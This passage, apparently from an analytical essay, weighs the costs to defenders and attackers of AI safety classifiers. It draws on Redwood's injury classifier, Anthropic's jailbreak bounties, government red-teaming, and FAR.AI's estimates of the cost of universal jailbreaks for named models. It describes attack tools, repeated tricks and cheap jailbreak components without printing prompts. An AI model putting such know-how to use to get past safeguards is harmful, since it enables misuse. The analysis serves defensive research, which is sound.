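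Contractors wrote descriptions of injuries that the classifier scored as safe, and the researchers retrained the classifier on these examples. A language model paraphrased some of them, and a later group of contractors used a tool that helped them rewrite text to lower the classifier's score. Together, the three rounds added 18,910 labelled training examples. The table gives the average time a contractor needed to find a failure.

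| | Before the three rounds | After |
|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| With the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |

Training the classifier on its failures roughly doubled the time contractors needed to find another one, but the tool offset most of that increase. Contractors who used the tool against the final classifier needed only six minutes more to find a failure than those who attacked the original by hand.

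At $15 an hour, the extra 13 minutes with the tool would cost an attacker $3.25 per failure. At $0.50 each, the 18,910 labels would cost the defender about $9,500, not counting the cost of writing the examples. The defender pays this only once, and the attacker's extra costs would reach the same sum after about 2,900 more failures.

Ordinary testing couldn't detect any improvement. The researchers had people label 100,033 random examples, of which 2,447 contained injuries, and every version of the classifier missed two or three of those. These miss rates came with a false positive rate of about 25%, which was acceptable only because the software could generate another continuation whenever the filter rejected one.

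A few months later, Redwood Research's *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* acknowledged that the classifier fell well short of the goal and that the first announcement had been too positive. Using the tool, a researcher had got a blatant injury past the classifier in only about 40 minutes. Redwood suspected that much of the measured gain came from the classifier recognising the style of the contractors' attacks. It also regretted updating the classifier only once while contractors were using the tool, because many of them had found a simple trick and kept repeating it. More frequent retraining might have forced them to find new tricks, which is also the reasoning behind rapid response.

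The classifier had only 304 million parameters, so a current model would probably learn more from the same labels. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) provides some support for this, although it measured computing instead of labels. Larger models were harder to attack, and if that trend continued, attacking would eventually take more computing than defending. At a fixed model size, however, the defender's computing had to grow faster than the attacker's. When the defender doubled the computing used to train against attacks, the attacker could keep a 2% success rate by using less than twice as much as before. The defender did even worse against a new type of attack.

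### Paying outsiders to find failures

Redwood's figures also show why deliberate attacks are a useful source of labels. The final classifier missed about one random example in 50,000, so finding a miss by random review would cost about $25,000 at $0.50 a label. A contractor with the tool could produce one in 26 minutes, which costs $6.50 at $15 an hour. Contractors tended to write borderline cases, so their failures differ from those found at random, but the price difference is large enough that a developer would want both kinds.

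Bounties apply the same idea to deployed filters. In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a version of its chemical weapons filter. Over a week, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats. Four people got answers to all eight forbidden questions, though Anthropic judged only one of their four methods to be clearly universal. It paid the four people $55,000 in total.

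That comes to $13,750 per winner, but only about $15 per hour of work by all participants. The four winners averaged 50 hours each, whereas the whole group spent about 925 hours per winner. An estimate of *F* based only on people who succeeded therefore leaves out most of the effort. The company also receives the unsuccessful attempts, which it can use as further examples of attacks.

Each attempt still has to be graded as a success or failure. Anthropic used a language model, which refused to grade about 1% of all submissions and 10% of those for one question. The company later found that 0.26% of all grading results would have changed if it had rerun the grader. That rate is small, but each error could make Anthropic miss one of the rare successes that the bounty was meant to find.

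Anthropic has continued to pay for attacks. *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* describes a reward of up to $25,000 for a verified universal jailbreak of the company's unreleased classifiers. This is meant to let Anthropic fix weaknesses before attackers have access. A bounty works less well if criminals will pay more for the same method. Anthropic says it watches for black markets in jailbreaks and may raise its rewards if they prove too low.

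Government testers can find weaknesses that the public would probably miss, because developers give them more information. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes work with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute. Both received unreleased classifiers, models with and without safeguards, internal documents and the classifiers' scores. The testers found vulnerabilities before and after deployment. In Anthropic's experience, public bounties bring in many varied reports, but expert teams are better at finding subtle attacks.

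The collaboration also exposed a limit of the cost model. Anthropic patched some of the vulnerabilities, but one universal jailbreak led it to restructure the safeguards. In such a case, more labels for the existing classifier may not solve the problem, however many are added. The company says it can often adjust a classifier in 1–10 days, while a new type of defence takes weeks to months.

After a failure is found and patched, someone also has to test the patch. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the UK institute took six hours to develop a jailbreak that worked on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking the final version.

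### What a new jailbreak costs

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* provides the best public evidence that attacking has become harder. It compares two leading AI systems released six months apart. For requests about biological misuse, the institute's experts needed ten minutes to find and apply a publicly known universal jailbreak to the earlier system. For the later one, they had to develop a new jailbreak, which took more than seven hours, or about forty times as long. However, the institute has found universal jailbreaks for every system it has tested.

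Other kinds of harm have received less protection. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by Davies, one of the institute's researchers, contrasts five hours for biological misuse with ten minutes for other harmful content. Some of the difference reflects how much developers spend on each subject. A subject with few legitimate uses is also easier to block, because the boundary is simpler to label.

More capable models aren't necessarily harder to jailbreak. UK AISI found almost no relationship between a model's score on graduate-level science questions and its resistance to attack (*R*² = 0.097). This is consistent with the finding that larger classifiers are harder to attack, because the science score measures the whole model's ability, not the size of any separate filter. But it suggests that defenders can't expect the cost of new jailbreaks to rise unless they keep paying for better safeguards.

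In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the AI research nonprofit FAR.AI estimates how much an attacker using its software would have to spend to find a jailbreak that works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field. For xAI's Grok 4.5, the cost was $58 across all the fields tested and $24 for cybersecurity alone. For Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, it was less than $300. The researchers found no such jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimate that finding one this way would probably cost more than $14,000.

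If responding to a new family costs $250, as in the cost model, the defender spends more than an attacker who pays $58 but far less than one who pays $14,000. Past investment in safeguards seems to decide which side has the advantage. But many of the cheap jailbreaks combine the same known components, so one good update might stop hundreds of them without the defender paying $250 for each.

The $14,000 is a statistical lower bound from a limited search. The technical report *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes tests of 1,000 randomly assembled jailbreaks and 500 that experts helped design. An attacker with a new idea might spend much less. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) had already reported a jailbreak of Fable 5 in June, though it may not meet FAR.AI's definition of a universal one.

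These figures don't show whether labelling costs are growing faster than attackers' costs, and no public series tracks both over time. Developers publish red-team hours and bounty payments but rarely what they spend on labels, and FAR.AI's first results compare four models at roughly the same time. The published hours also come from skilled volunteers and professionals. A typical criminal would probably take longer, as UK AISI expects of novices, but a well-funded group could employ better attackers for months and wouldn't report what it found.

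### Costs that attackers can't easily automate

Attackers also have a labelling problem, because they can easily generate 100,000 variants but must then work out which replies are correct. In Anthropic's public test, participants got automated feedback on whether an answer contained enough detail. A real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out, which could be slow and dangerous in chemistry. Even with that feedback, participants who had answered seven of the eight questions needed at least three more hours for the last one.

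The attacker's need to check answers protects some subjects better than others. Someone who asks for an exploit can often test it automatically by running it. The argument that labelling costs will outgrow attackers' costs is therefore more convincing for cybersecurity than for chemical weapons, where the attacker may need an expert as much as the defender does.

Banning accounts makes each attempt more expensive. Suppose an operator bans an account after ten blocked attempts and a new account costs $1. At a success rate of 0.53%, an attacker needs about 189 attempts and 19 accounts for each success, which raises the cost of a success from $1.89 to about $21. If identity checks raised the price of an account to $50, a success would cost about $940. But an operator that bans too readily will also lose honest users, such as security professionals. If anyone can download a model's weights, there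 are no accounts to ban, and the developer can't patch copies people already have.

Sharing a jailbreak spreads the cost of developing it over many attackers, but also makes it easier for defenders to find. Anthropic therefore pays specialist firms to monitor public forums and black markets. An attacker who keeps a method private bears the whole cost of developing it, and a bounty hunter may still find it too.

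Exposure helps only if the defender acts on it. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* notes that some successful jailbreaks used components that anyone could find online in about fifteen minutes. The developers of the weaker models could have found them just as easily. Attackers can also switch to whichever model is easiest to break, so one company's spending on labels may mainly move misuse to a competitor's model.

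### When one success is enough

Most of these comparisons assume that the attacker needs many successes. In its case for its weapons filters, Anthropic similarly assumes that an amateur trying to build a weapon would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. A fix that takes a few days could then interrupt the project. The company acknowledges that its protection is weaker if a little help would be enough.

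Peng and colleagues likewise warn against relying on rapid response alone where a single reply could cause substantial harm. The method is more promising if people usually try a new jailbreak on a minor request first, because the operator may then see it before anyone uses it for a serious one.

A filter with a 95% chance of stopping all of 100,000 independent attempts could let through no more than about one in 2 million. The 0.53% success rate after Anthropic's retraining test was about 10,000 times higher. Variants of one attack aren't independent, so the true requirement may be less strict, but confirming a rate close to one in 2 million would take millions of labelled attacks. When a single reply can give dangerous help, a developer would probably gain more from restricting who can use the capability than from buying more labels.
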